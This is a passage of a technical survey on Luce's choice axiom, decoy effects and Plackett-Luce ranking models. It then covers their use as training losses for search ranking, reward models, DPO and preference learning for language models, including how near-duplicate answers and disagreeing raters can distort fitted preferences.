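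In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported choices that violate regularity. Suppose a shop sells a cheap camera that takes mediocre pictures and an expensive one that takes good pictures, then adds a third that costs slightly more than the cheap one and takes worse pictures. The cheap camera is better than this decoy on both price and quality, while the expensive one is better only on quality. Huber, Payne and Puto found that adding such a decoy can raise the share of people who choose the item that is better than it in both respects. Simonson and Tversky's pen experiment, in which adding a worse pen raised the good pen's share from 36% to 46%, showed the same effect.

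The decoy effect has replicated inconsistently. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when they described products by numbers, but generally not when people saw pictures or experienced the products themselves. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported in the same year that only 11 of their 91 attempts produced a reliable effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to notice that one item beats the decoy and to have no strong prior preference between the other two. Detecting it also takes a large sample. A rise from 36% to 46% equals two standard errors only with about 190 people in each group, and a smaller rise would need many more. The effect therefore seems to be real but limited to certain conditions. It proves that random utility models are not universally true of people, but it doesn't show that they fail in most choices.

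In Ahmmed and Tuhin's credit card example, five paraphrases of a wrong answer similarly raised the AI system's probability for that answer's own wording from 0.030 to more than 0.5, which no random utility model with fixed values allows.

Regularity is not enough to guarantee that a random utility model exists. With four items, the probability that A is above B but below both C and D is

P(A from {A, B}) − P(A from {A, B, C}) − P(A from {A, B, D}) + P(A from {A, B, C, D})

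and it cannot be negative. If a person picks A with probability 0.60 against B, 0.35 when either C or D joins them and 0.05 when both do, every addition lowers A's probability, as regularity requires. But the expression equals −0.05, so no random utility model fits. Block and Marschak found the full set of these inequalities. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, credit Jean-Claude Falmagne with showing that regularity is only the first layer of them.

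### Do people get noisier as they rank?

In a 1974 study of occupational prestige, Skvoretz and colleagues found qualified support for the choice axiom but none for Luce's Ranking Postulate, which treats a ranking as a sequence of choices. They concluded that rankings could still measure prestige if the researcher structured the ranking task suitably.

Economists took up rankings in 1981, when Steven Beggs, Scott Cardell and Jerry Hausman studied the potential demand for electric cars. They had people rank descriptions of hypothetical vehicles and treated each ranking as a series of choices, as in the Plackett-Luce model. According to *Willingness to Pay for Electric Vehicles and Their Attributes*, the survey targeted households with several cars and driving habits likely to suit an electric one. The study still predicted a small market, chiefly because of the cars' limited range, and found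 large differences in taste. Those differences are a reason to doubt that one set of weights could describe all the rankings, even in a group selected to be similar.

Chapman and Staelin found in 1982 that their estimates changed as they added lower places from the rankings. Under the Plackett-Luce model, using full rankings instead of only first places should make the coefficients more precise but leave them about the same. Hausman and Paul Ruud, in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* (1987), found that the coefficients often shrank steadily towards zero, as if the scale of the noise grew from one place to the next. They developed a model that allows for this. The usual explanation is that people know what they like best but find it tiring to sort the rest.

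Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, showed that the same pattern can appear when nobody gets tired at all. They imagined people who draw one value for each of three items and sort the values without error. The items' scores are 2.221, 1.111 and 0, and the noise is uniform, with the same variance as the standard Gumbel. The six rankings then have these probabilities:

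| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 44/96 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 20/96 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 20/96 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 5/96 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 5/96 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2/96 |

Items 2 and 3 come first with probabilities 25/96 and 7/96, so the odds of item 2 against item 3 for first place are about 3.6 to 1. Among people who rank item 1 first, the odds of item 2 against item 3 for second place are only 44 to 20, or 2.2 to 1. An analyst who assumes Gumbel noise will conclude that people choose their second item more carelessly than their first. With very large samples, fitting the model to first places gives scores of 2.213 and 1.273 for items 1 and 2, while fitting it to full rankings gives 1.845 and 0.882.

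Normal noise has almost the same effect. The fitted scores fall from 2.326 and 1.304 with first places alone to 1.974 and 0.952 with full rankings. Here even the fitted choice probabilities get worse. Item 1 comes first with probability 0.686, which the fit to first places reproduces, while the fit to full rankings gives 0.667.

Horse races offer some support for this explanation. Lo and Bacon-Shone's corrections for second and third place also flatten the probabilities, and a ranker's fatigue can't be the cause because no person decides the order of finish. But exponential noise distorts the lower places in the opposite direction, so the wrong noise distribution does not always make them look noisier. Yan and Yoo's example shows that shrinking coefficients are poor evidence of fatigue, though the people in Hausman and Ruud's data may still have ranked inconsistently.

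Some people probably can't rank a long list reliably, and combining their answers with those of people who can creates its own bias. *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities* (2012) addresses this by estimating how many items each person can rank reliably. The model can then use more than the first choice from people who can rank several items, without other people's unreliable answers distorting the result.

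Another approach assumes much less about the noise. Yan and Yoo (2019), in *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data*, proposed an estimator that, with full rankings, allows people's tastes to differ and the noise to be correlated or have a different spread for each item. But the error of the basic version shrinks only with the cube root of the number of people, so halving it takes eight times as many people instead of the usual four.

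### Sushi, elections and stock cars

Ragain and Ugander (2019) made a broader comparison in *Choosing to Rank*, keeping the successive-choice assumption but replacing Luce's formula for each choice with two more flexible models. In the context-dependent model, each item on offer can raise or lower the others' scores. In the Markov chain model, a person's attention jumps between items at rates that differ from pair to pair, and the probability of choosing an item is the long-run share of time that attention spends on it. Both models include Luce's formula as a special case, and neither is a random utility model.

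The data included 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the ballots from three Irish constituencies in 2002 and the finishing orders of 35 NASCAR races from the same year. Each constituency supplied between 29,988 and 64,081 ballots, and voters could rank as many candidates as they liked. Ragain and Ugander fitted each model to four fifths of the rankings and tested it on the rest, rotating the fifth they left out. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of the test rankings, so lower is better. The middle column gives the results for the largest context-dependent model they tried.

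| Rankings | Plackett-Luce | Context-dependent | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 14.24 | 13.47 | 13.91 |
| Dublin North | 8.36 | 7.59 | 8.15 |
| Dublin West | 6.36 | 5.86 | 6.12 |
| Meath | 8.46 | 7.56 | 8.05 |
| NASCAR | 113.0 | 102.6 | 95.6 |

The standard errors are about 0.02 for the sushi and election figures, so these differences are not due to chance. Guessing at random among the ten-item orders would score 15.10 on the sushi data. The Plackett-Luce model improved on that by 0.86 and the context-dependent model by 1.63. The context-dependent model made the typical sushi ranking about 2.2 times as likely as the Plackett-Luce model did. It did not have this advantage on ten smaller collections of complete rankings, where it scored 5.54 and the Plackett-Luce model 5.52. The Markov chain model did better than both, at 5.20.

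Ragain and Ugander also compared the models' predictions for each place in the ranking. All the models predicted first places about equally well, and the flexible models' advantage came from lower places. In the elections, a voter's fourth candidate was harder to predict than the third, even though fewer candidates remained, probably because many voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop.

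A mixed population would produce that pattern. In the town above, knowing that a commuter ranked one bus first made the other bus a strong favourite for second place, although no individual's weights had changed. The context-dependent model can imitate this by raising the scores of a party's other candidates once one of them is no longer available. Its success is strong evidence against using a single set of weights for all voters, but it is not evidence that any one voter violates Luce's axiom, which cannot be determined from one ballot per voter.

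In the same study, the Plackett-Luce formula fit the sushi data slightly better when applied from worst to best (a score of 14.13) than from best to worst (14.24). Researchers had earlier analysed this data set in the wrong order by mistake, and that mistake would have improved the fit.

The comparison also included the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of items it orders differently from a central ranking. It scored 34.94 on the sushi data, far worse than random guessing. Since the Mallows model can reproduce random guessing, that score probably reflects the approximate method used to fit the model more than the model itself.

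### How much data a test needs

In 1959 Luce considered the simplest possible test of the axiom, comparing the odds of choosing one item over another when the two are offered alone with the same odds when a third is present. He calculated that a precise answer would take thousands of observations. The number of choice sets in which the axiom might fail grows very quickly as items are added.

Seshadri and Ugander proved how hard the general problem is. They asked how many choices a test needs in order to catch any violation of at least a given size, whatever form it takes, while rarely rejecting the axiom when it is true. The size δ of a violation is the distance from the observed behaviour to the nearest behaviour that has weights, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event. Let d be the sum of the sizes of all the choice sets under study. Apart from a correction for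 how the sets overlap, the number of choices must grow at least in proportion to

√d/δ²

When every possible choice set from n items is included, d is about n × 2^(n−1), so the requirement grows exponentially with n. With the correction included, increasing n from 20 to 40 raises the bound by a factor of about 860.

The proof starts with a person who picks every item in every set equally often. It then tilts the probabilities along cycles, the same kind that Alós-Ferrer and Mihm used to characterise Luce's rule. Around a cycle, an item's probability goes up in one choice set and down in the next, so that each item's expected total number of wins stays the same. The fitted weights depend only on those totals, so they don't reveal the tilt. Because each cycle can tilt in either direction and the tester doesn't know which, a single choice from a set carries no information about the tilt, and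 only repeated observations of the same set begin to reveal it. With d possible combinations of a set and a chosen item, the tester needs on the order of √d observations before any combination is likely to occur twice.

The lower bound on the number of choices needed is smaller for smaller collections of sets. It grows in proportion to the number of items if only pairs matter, and does not grow with the number of items if the experimenter compares them in a ring, each with the next. Seshadri and Ugander suggest the ring as a sensible design when data are scarce, although it can only reveal violations that show up around the ring. Existing tests may need more choices than these minimums. A standard test that estimates every choice probability separately needs a number proportional to d, not √d, and nobody had found a test that closes the gap.

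A tester who suspects a particular violation needs far less data than the exponential amount required when the tester doesn't know which violation to look for. In the town with two kinds of commuter, if the pairwise probabilities are already known, the gap between 0.435 and 1/3 equals two standard errors after about 95 choices from all three options.

Since 1977, economists have formally tested the axiom mostly by removing an item, fitting the weights again and checking whether they have changed. The best-known test of this kind is Hausman and McFadden's. In simulations by Fry and Harris and by Cheng and Long, such tests were unreliable at realistic sample sizes. Cheng and Long found that, even with very large samples, the tests often reject the axiom when the data come from a model that satisfies it, and often accept it when the data come from a model that doesn't. A published result from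 such a test is therefore weak evidence about the axiom, whether the test rejects or accepts it. Offering the same people the same items with and without a suspected near-duplicate is a much more informative experiment.

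## Rankings as training data for machine learning, 2007 to 2026

Statisticians use the Plackett-Luce model to describe how people produce rankings, and machine learning researchers also use it as a loss function, a quantity that a training program tries to make small. The program adjusts a scoring function to make the rankings in the training data as probable as possible under the model. Training can succeed even if the model describes the rankers badly, so successful training is not in itself evidence for Luce's axiom.

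### Listwise losses in web search

A search engine scores every page that matches a query and sorts the pages by score. Its developers train the scoring function on pages that human judges have graded for relevance. They can't train directly on the number of misplaced pages, because that number stays the same when a score changes slightly and jumps when two pages swap places. Microsoft's RankNet avoided this problem in 2005 by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of pages.

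In 2007 Zhe Cao and colleagues proposed treating the whole list of pages as one training example. A list has too many possible orders to score them all, so their method, ListNet, uses each page's probability of being ranked first. It applies Luce's formula to the judges' grades and to the model's scores, then penalises the difference between the two sets of probabilities. Grades of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become target probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

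ListMLE, which Fen Xia and colleagues published in 2008, uses the full product formula. If the pages are numbered in the correct order, its loss is minus the logarithm of that order's Plackett-Luce probability:

loss = sum over k from 1 to K − 1 of [log(e^(u_k) + ... + e^(u_K)) − u_k]

If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C has probability 8/21 and a loss of 0.965. When the data always give the same order, the program can keep lowering the loss by moving the scores further apart. The probabilities then serve only as a smooth substitute for sorting, not as estimates of how often a judge would rank the pages differently, so it matters little for this purpose whether people obey the axiom.

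### Taking pairs from a ranking

A researcher can fit scores to rankings by maximising the full Plackett-Luce likelihood, as ListMLE does, or by splitting each ranking into pairs (36 for a ranking of nine items) and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to those. Hossein Azari Soufiani and colleagues called this splitting "rank breaking" and worked out in 2013 and 2014 which selections of pairs give estimates that converge to the true weights as the data accumulate.

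Using all the pairs in each ranking gives the correct odds. With weights 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, A stands above B in 70 of every 105 rankings and below B in 35, so the odds are 2 to 1, the ratio of their weights. Using only adjacent pairs lowers the odds to 50/29, or about 1.72 to 1, because A stands immediately above B in 50 of the 105 rankings (ABC and CAB) and immediately below B in 29 (BAC and CBA).

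The bias arises because the result of a comparison affects whether the two items are adjacent. C comes between A and B in 26 of the 105 rankings, and A is on top in 20 of those, so leaving them out of the comparison between A and B removes too many of A's wins. The other pairs are biased in the same way. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the adjacent pairs gives A, B and C weights of about 2.9, 1.8 and 1.

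A smaller selection of pairs can still give the right odds if it follows the stages of the Plackett-Luce model. A comes first in 60 of the 105 rankings and B in 30, so comparing the first-placed item with every other item again gives odds of 2 to 1. But this depends on the axiom. In the earlier example with normal noise and two equal rivals, a pair with odds of 2 to 1 had first-place odds of 2.13 to 1. Using all the pairs is safer because, under any random utility model, A ranks above B exactly as often as A would beat B in a separate comparison. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to normal-noise rankings then introduces only the small error from using a logistic curve in place of a normal one.

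All-pairs fitting is less precise than using the full likelihood because pairs from the same ranking are not independent. If A is above B and B is above C, A must be above C. Suppose the Plackett-Luce model holds and all the items are equally good. To match the precision of the full likelihood, the all-pairs method then needs about 6% more rankings when people rank four items and 14% more when they rank nine. A ranking of nine items contains 36 pairs but carries only about as much information as 12 independent comparisons. An analyst who treated the 36 pairs as independent would report standard errors too small by a factor of about 1.8.

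### Reward models trained on rankings

OpenAI's InstructGPT project brought the all-pairs method to language models in 2022. Workers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Long Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. A second stage of training then changed the language model so that its answers scored higher. For a ranking of K answers, the reward model's loss is

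−(2/(K(K − 1))) × sum over all pairs of log[1/(1 + e^(−(u_w − u_l)))]

where w is the higher-ranked answer in the pair and l is the lower-ranked one. Dividing by the number of pairs gives every ranking the same total influence.

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples. Each answer appeared in up to eight pairs, so the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They then kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step, which stopped the overfitting. This also saved computation, because the network scored each answer only once.

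Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared this loss with the full likelihood. They assumed that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that each score is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer. Under these assumptions, both methods estimate the true coefficients with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of rankings. The full likelihood is more efficient in large samples. They proved a weaker guarantee for it in smaller samples, because its error bound grows with K², but they think a better proof would remove most of that difference.

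They also simulated rankings of four and nine answers with three features, using between 10 and 500 rankings. The full likelihood had the smaller error as the samples grew, and its advantage was larger with nine answers. The simulated rankers followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly, so the comparison doesn't show which loss is better for human rankings. If the noise in human rankings isn't Gumbel, the full likelihood can distort the scores, as it did in Yan and Yoo's example, while the all-pairs loss still uses the correct pairwise proportions.

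A good fit to the rankings does not guarantee good answers either. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which choosing the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however large the sample. The data contain little information about some answers, so their scores can come out too high by chance. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each score solves this problem. They see a similar benefit in the usual practice of penalising a language model for moving far from its original behaviour.

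### Direct preference optimisation with rankings

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO is best known for its use with pairwise comparisons, but they also derived a version for rankings.

Fix a prompt, and let π_0(y) be the probability that the original language model produces answer y. The usual goal is to find new probabilities π(y) that make the following quantity as large as possible:

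average of u(y) − β × average of log(π(y)/π_0(y))

Both averages are over answers drawn from the new model. The first rewards high scores, the second penalises movement away from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

π*(y) = π_0(y) e^(u(y)/β)/Z

where Z is the sum of π_0(y) e^(u(y)/β) over every possible answer, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the goal turns it into β log Z minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from π*. The divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best model.

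Nobody can compute Z, because a language model can produce too many answers. But solving the equation for the score gives

u(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_0(y)) + β log Z

and the weight of answer y is therefore

v(y) = Z^β × (π*(y)/π_0(y))^β

Every answer to the same prompt has the same factor Z^β. In the product formula, that factor appears in the numerator of each fraction and in every term of its denominator, so it cancels. The trainer can replace π* with the model being trained, write s_i = β log(π(y_i)/π_0(y_i)), and use the ListMLE loss with s in place of u:

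loss = sum over k from 1 to K − 1 of [log(e^(s_k) + ... + e^(s_K)) − s_k]

With two answers, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose training has made answer A 16 times as likely as it was originally, made B four times as likely and left C unchanged. If β is 0.5, their weights are 4, 2 and 1, and the ranking A, B, C has a loss of 0.965. With a smaller β, probabilities must change much more to produce the same odds. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the factor by which A's probability increases must be 1,024 times the factor for B to give A odds of 2 to 1 over B.

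Z cancels in any Thurstone-type model, whether or not Luce's axiom holds, because only score differences matter in these models. With normal noise, however, the loss for a ranking would contain nested integrals. Luce's axiom gives a loss that a computer can evaluate quickly.

### Training on unreliable or partial rankings

Several studies from 2026 adapt this ranking loss to rankings that contain errors or leave some items unordered. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, deal with errors. They assume that the recorded ranking may be wrong with probability up to ρ and that the true ranking is then the one with the largest loss. The new loss is

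(1 − ρ) × (loss of the recorded ranking) + ρ × (largest loss of any ranking)

The program can find the largest loss without checking all K! rankings, because the worst one always runs from the lowest score to the highest. In the product formula, the numerators multiply to the same number in every order, while the denominators are largest when items with larger weights are ranked later. For items A, B and C with weights 4, 2 and 1, the worst order is C, B, A, with a loss of 3.045. If ρ is 0.1 and the recorded order is A, B, C, the loss rises from 0.965 to 1.173. The extra term grows as the scores move apart, so it discourages overconfidence.

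In their experiments on language models, the change largely preserved performance when the rankings were clean and improved it when they were noisy, particularly when the errors were severe and near the top. It also made longer lists of answers more reliable when a reward model ranked the answers during training.

Often the data only divide the items into groups. A film service may know which films someone liked but not how they would rank them. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, show why the exact Plackett-Luce probability is hard to compute in this case. With k liked items, one must add up k! orders, or 2^k terms with a better formula. They replace the sum with the probability that k independent draws, each in proportion to weight, pick every liked item exactly once. If W is the total weight of all the items, this is

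k! × (product of v_i/W over the liked items)

The substitute is never larger than the exact probability, because it also counts repeated draws as failures. Suppose a person likes A and B but not C, and the items have weights 4, 2 and 1. The exact probability that A and B take the top two places is 64/105, or 0.610, while the substitute gives 0.327. The two are closer when the disliked items have more total weight. With ten items like C instead of one, the exact probability is 0.077 and the substitute gives 0.063. In tests of film, product and conversational recommendation, the method consistently beat other versions of DPO.

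In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use data with one good answer and several unranked bad ones, so they need only the first factor of the product formula. To obtain bad answers, they delete or reverse a requirement in the instruction, such as an encouraging tone, and have a language model answer the altered version. Their data set has 31,088 instructions. They report that training with several bad answers gave a stronger learning signal.

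Automatic tests can also supply the comparisons. Yamashita and colleagues developed a method that adds up the probabilities of all the rankings consistent with a set of test results. They tried it on a small programming task, in which the program had to print "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Each input from 1 to 60 was a separate test. The goal of training was a 90% chance of producing a program that passed every test, with a limit of 512,000 sampled programs. The table shows how many of 15 runs, five for each of three pairs of numbers, reached that goal.

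| Feedback used in training | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Reward only for passing every test | 0 of 15 |
| Reward for the fraction of tests passed | 7 of 15 |
| Partial order from the test results | 15 of 15 |

The runs with the partial order needed about 100,000 programs on average. The fraction of tests passed was a misleading reward because a program could pass most tests and still fail a rare case. When the two numbers were 3 and 11, the only input that required "FizzBuzz" was 33. After 153,600 programs, the models trained on that reward passed 98% of the tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of passing the test for 33. Under the partial order, a gain elsewhere can't compensate for failing on 33.

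Yamashita and colleagues also used the same Plackett-Luce likelihood with programs ordered by the fraction of tests they passed. That version was slower on the first two pairs of numbers and missed the goal in two runs on the third, so the formula was not the source of the advantage.

All four studies adopt the Plackett-Luce model without testing it. There is little to test in the programming task and in Hong and colleagues' data, because a rule or the way the answers were made determines which answer is better. Testing matters more for clicks and ratings, which come from people's choices.

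### A test of calibration

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probabilities predicted by ranking models were calibrated. For example, an order predicted with probability 0.3 should occur in 30% of such cases. A model can be calibrated for every pair of items but not for full rankings. Suppose all six orders of three items are equally common, but a model gives probability 1/3 to each of ABC and CBA and 1/12 to each of the other four. It correctly predicts even odds for every pair, but gives two of the rankings twice their true probability.

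The Plackett-Luce and Mallows models were both generally poorly calibrated on two real data sets, about films and politics. The best predictions for pairs came from a method that trains a separate classifier for each pair of items, but these predictions lost their good calibration when Thies and colleagues converted them into Plackett-Luce weights.

That result is more informative than the general finding, because poor calibration can also come from a poor scoring function. If the pairwise probabilities had obeyed the product rule, converting them to weights would have left them unchanged. The violation came either from people's preferences in these data or from the classifiers' separate errors, and the experiment doesn't show which. Calibration was lost even on pairs, so the problem arose before any extension to rankings.

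Thies and colleagues also examined reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model must find the best of four answers. Developers often train such models on pairs, so using Luce's formula to turn the scores into probabilities for all four answers, as they did, is a practical use of the extension from pairs to lists. Models with better calibration tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and for detecting answers that miss the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Because the benchmark fixes the best answer in advance, it doesn't show whether the probabilities match the choices of people offered four answers.

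### Other noise in reward models

Fang and colleagues include alternatives to the logistic curve in their list of current approaches to training language models. Switching to the normal curve should change little on ordinary pairs, but the choice matters more for mislabelled ones. Suppose a reward model gives a 99% probability that one answer is better, but the other is labelled as better. The loss is 4.6 with either curve. If the score difference doubles, the loss rises to 9.2 with the logistic curve and 13.3 with the normal curve, so a few wrong labels can have more influence under normal noise.

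To test whether Gumbel noise fits human judgments of answers, an experimenter would have to collect choices or rankings of three or more answers and compare how well the models predict them. Researchers have done this with horse races and memory tests.

### Near-duplicate answers

The main criticism of the axiom in reward learning concerns answers that say nearly the same thing. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that such answers are normal for text, since almost any answer can be reworded without changing its value to the reader. Debreu's example of two recordings of the same symphony is thus typical for language models.

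In their simplest example, 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. People choose among three answers, two of the more popular kind and one of the other. Those who prefer the popular kind split evenly between its two versions, so the three answers receive 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. A reward model based on Luce's axiom fits these shares exactly by giving the third answer 4/3 the weight of each of the others, and so a higher score. A language model trained to produce high-scoring answers then learns to give the kind that most people like less.

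Xu and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the popular kind makes up a larger share of the answers on offer than of the choices, averaged over questions that include both kinds. Suppose the language model writes the popular kind 80% of the time. In sets of four answers that include both kinds, the popular kind then makes up 66% of the answers, which is more than the 60% of people who prefer it. With enough data, the trained model produces only the unpopular kind. Direct preference optimisation fails in the same way because it has the same best model. In pairs that include both kinds, each kind supplies half the answers, so the trained model favours the kind that most people prefer.

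An experiment produced the same reversal in a real reward model. The prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 generated short answers and GPT-4 generated more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and otherwise to choose as someone trying to learn about the question would. The simulated annotators picked an informative answer about 70% of the time, whether the set contained one of each kind or one short answer and three informative ones.

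Xu and colleagues trained reward models on 800 questions of each type and tested them on new pairs. The reward model predicted about 70% of the choices after training on pairs, but fewer than half after training on sets of four, when it tended to score the short answers higher. Xu and colleagues used a single prompt and no human annotators, though they say other prompts gave similar results. The reversal also follows from arithmetic, since each informative answer in a set of four receives about 23% of the choices and the short one 30%.

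Some training methods can go wrong even with pairs. Inclusive learning aims to make a language model reflect the range of preferences in a population, using the model's probability for each answer as that answer's weight. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the first of two ideas. Each wording of the first idea should then be 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. If both ideas have ten wordings, the model expresses the first idea 60% of the time, as intended. If the second has 100 wordings, the first idea's share falls to 15/115, or 13%. Longer answers usually have more possible wordings, so the method would favour them. DPO avoids this problem because its weights measure how much each answer's probability has changed from the original model.

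### Which kinds of feedback are safe

Xu and colleagues tentatively suggest that converting a choice from several answers into pairwise choices might be more robust. The obvious conversion, which counts the chosen answer as having beaten each of the other three, doesn't help in their example. Seven of every ten annotators pick an informative answer, and each of these choices gives one win over the short answer and two over other informative ones. The other three annotators pick the short answer, and each of their choices gives three wins over informative answers. The short answer therefore comes out ahead by 9 to 7, the same odds that Luce's formula gives.

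Full rankings help. Suppose 70% of annotators rank all three informative answers above the short one, 30% rank them all below it, and everyone orders the informative answers at random. The true probability that an informative answer beats the short one is then 0.70, and the next table gives the fitted probabilities.

| Feedback | How the model uses it | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Choice from a pair | Bradley-Terry formula | 0.70 |
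| Choice from four | Luce's formula | 0.44 |
| Choice from four | Winner paired with each loser | 0.44 |
| Ranking of four | Full Plackett-Luce likelihood | 0.80 |
| Ranking of four | All six pairs | 0.70 |

The full likelihood gets the direction of the preference right but overstates its strength. Annotators who prefer informative answers rank three of them above the short one, and the likelihood counts this as three separate choices against it. The all-pairs loss gives the correct figure. InstructGPT's method therefore avoids the reversal, provided that each annotator's ranking matches the choices that annotator would make in pairwise comparisons.

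Ahmmed and Tuhin's correction for near-copies would also work here. If each of the three informative answers counts as a third of an option, Luce's formula recovers the 0.70 from choices alone.

### Raters who disagree

All-pairs training can still go wrong when raters have different tastes. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers B, R, G and the other 40% rank them R, G, B. A majority prefers B to R, so if the data contain only those two answers, the Bradley-Terry model gives B the higher score. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, R wins 70% of its comparisons and B only 60%, because everybody prefers R to G. The fitted model then gives R the highest score and a 58% chance of beating B, although only 40% of people prefer R to B.

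*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports the same kind of reversal in an experiment. With two possible answers, a language model trained on synthetic preferences almost always gave the majority's choice. When the data included a third answer, the model switched almost entirely to the other original answer. This violates Arrow's voting condition and is a different failure from the one Xu and colleagues found. The fitted scores obey Luce's axiom, but no set of scores can match the pairwise majorities and their sizes.

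The alternative in that experiment was a maximal lottery, which chooses answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer beats its choice more than half the time on average. It kept choosing the majority's answer whether or not the third answer was present. It uses the pairwise proportions directly and needs no scores. In the example with B, R and G, it would always choose B, which leaves 40% of people with their least favourite answer every time.

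Offering users several answers may serve such a population better. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study a language model that gives k answers, from which the user picks one. They want the user to prefer one of those answers to a rival model's single answer as often as possible. The best rate that any method can guarantee against every rival is k/(k + 1), or 80% with four answers and 90% with nine.

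When the model draws its answers independently, the limit follows from supposing that a rival copies it. All k + 1 answers then come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the user's favourite, and the rival wins one time in k + 1. Cai and Zheng proved that some model achieves the limit. Drawing more answers from a maximal lottery may not help, because it can produce the same answer every time. With four draws, a model that gave B half the time and R half the time would leave out B one time in 16, and R equally often.

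The theorem covers users with fixed rankings and populations in which each person follows the Plackett-Luce model with their own weights. The Plackett-Luce version has the same weakness that Debreu found in Luce's axiom. Four identical copies of an answer count as four options, so together they win 80% of the time against one equally good rival, even though they give the user no more choice than a single copy would. In the version with fixed rankings, extra copies do not raise an answer's chance of winning. Cai and Zheng prove both versions mathematically but do not test them on human users.
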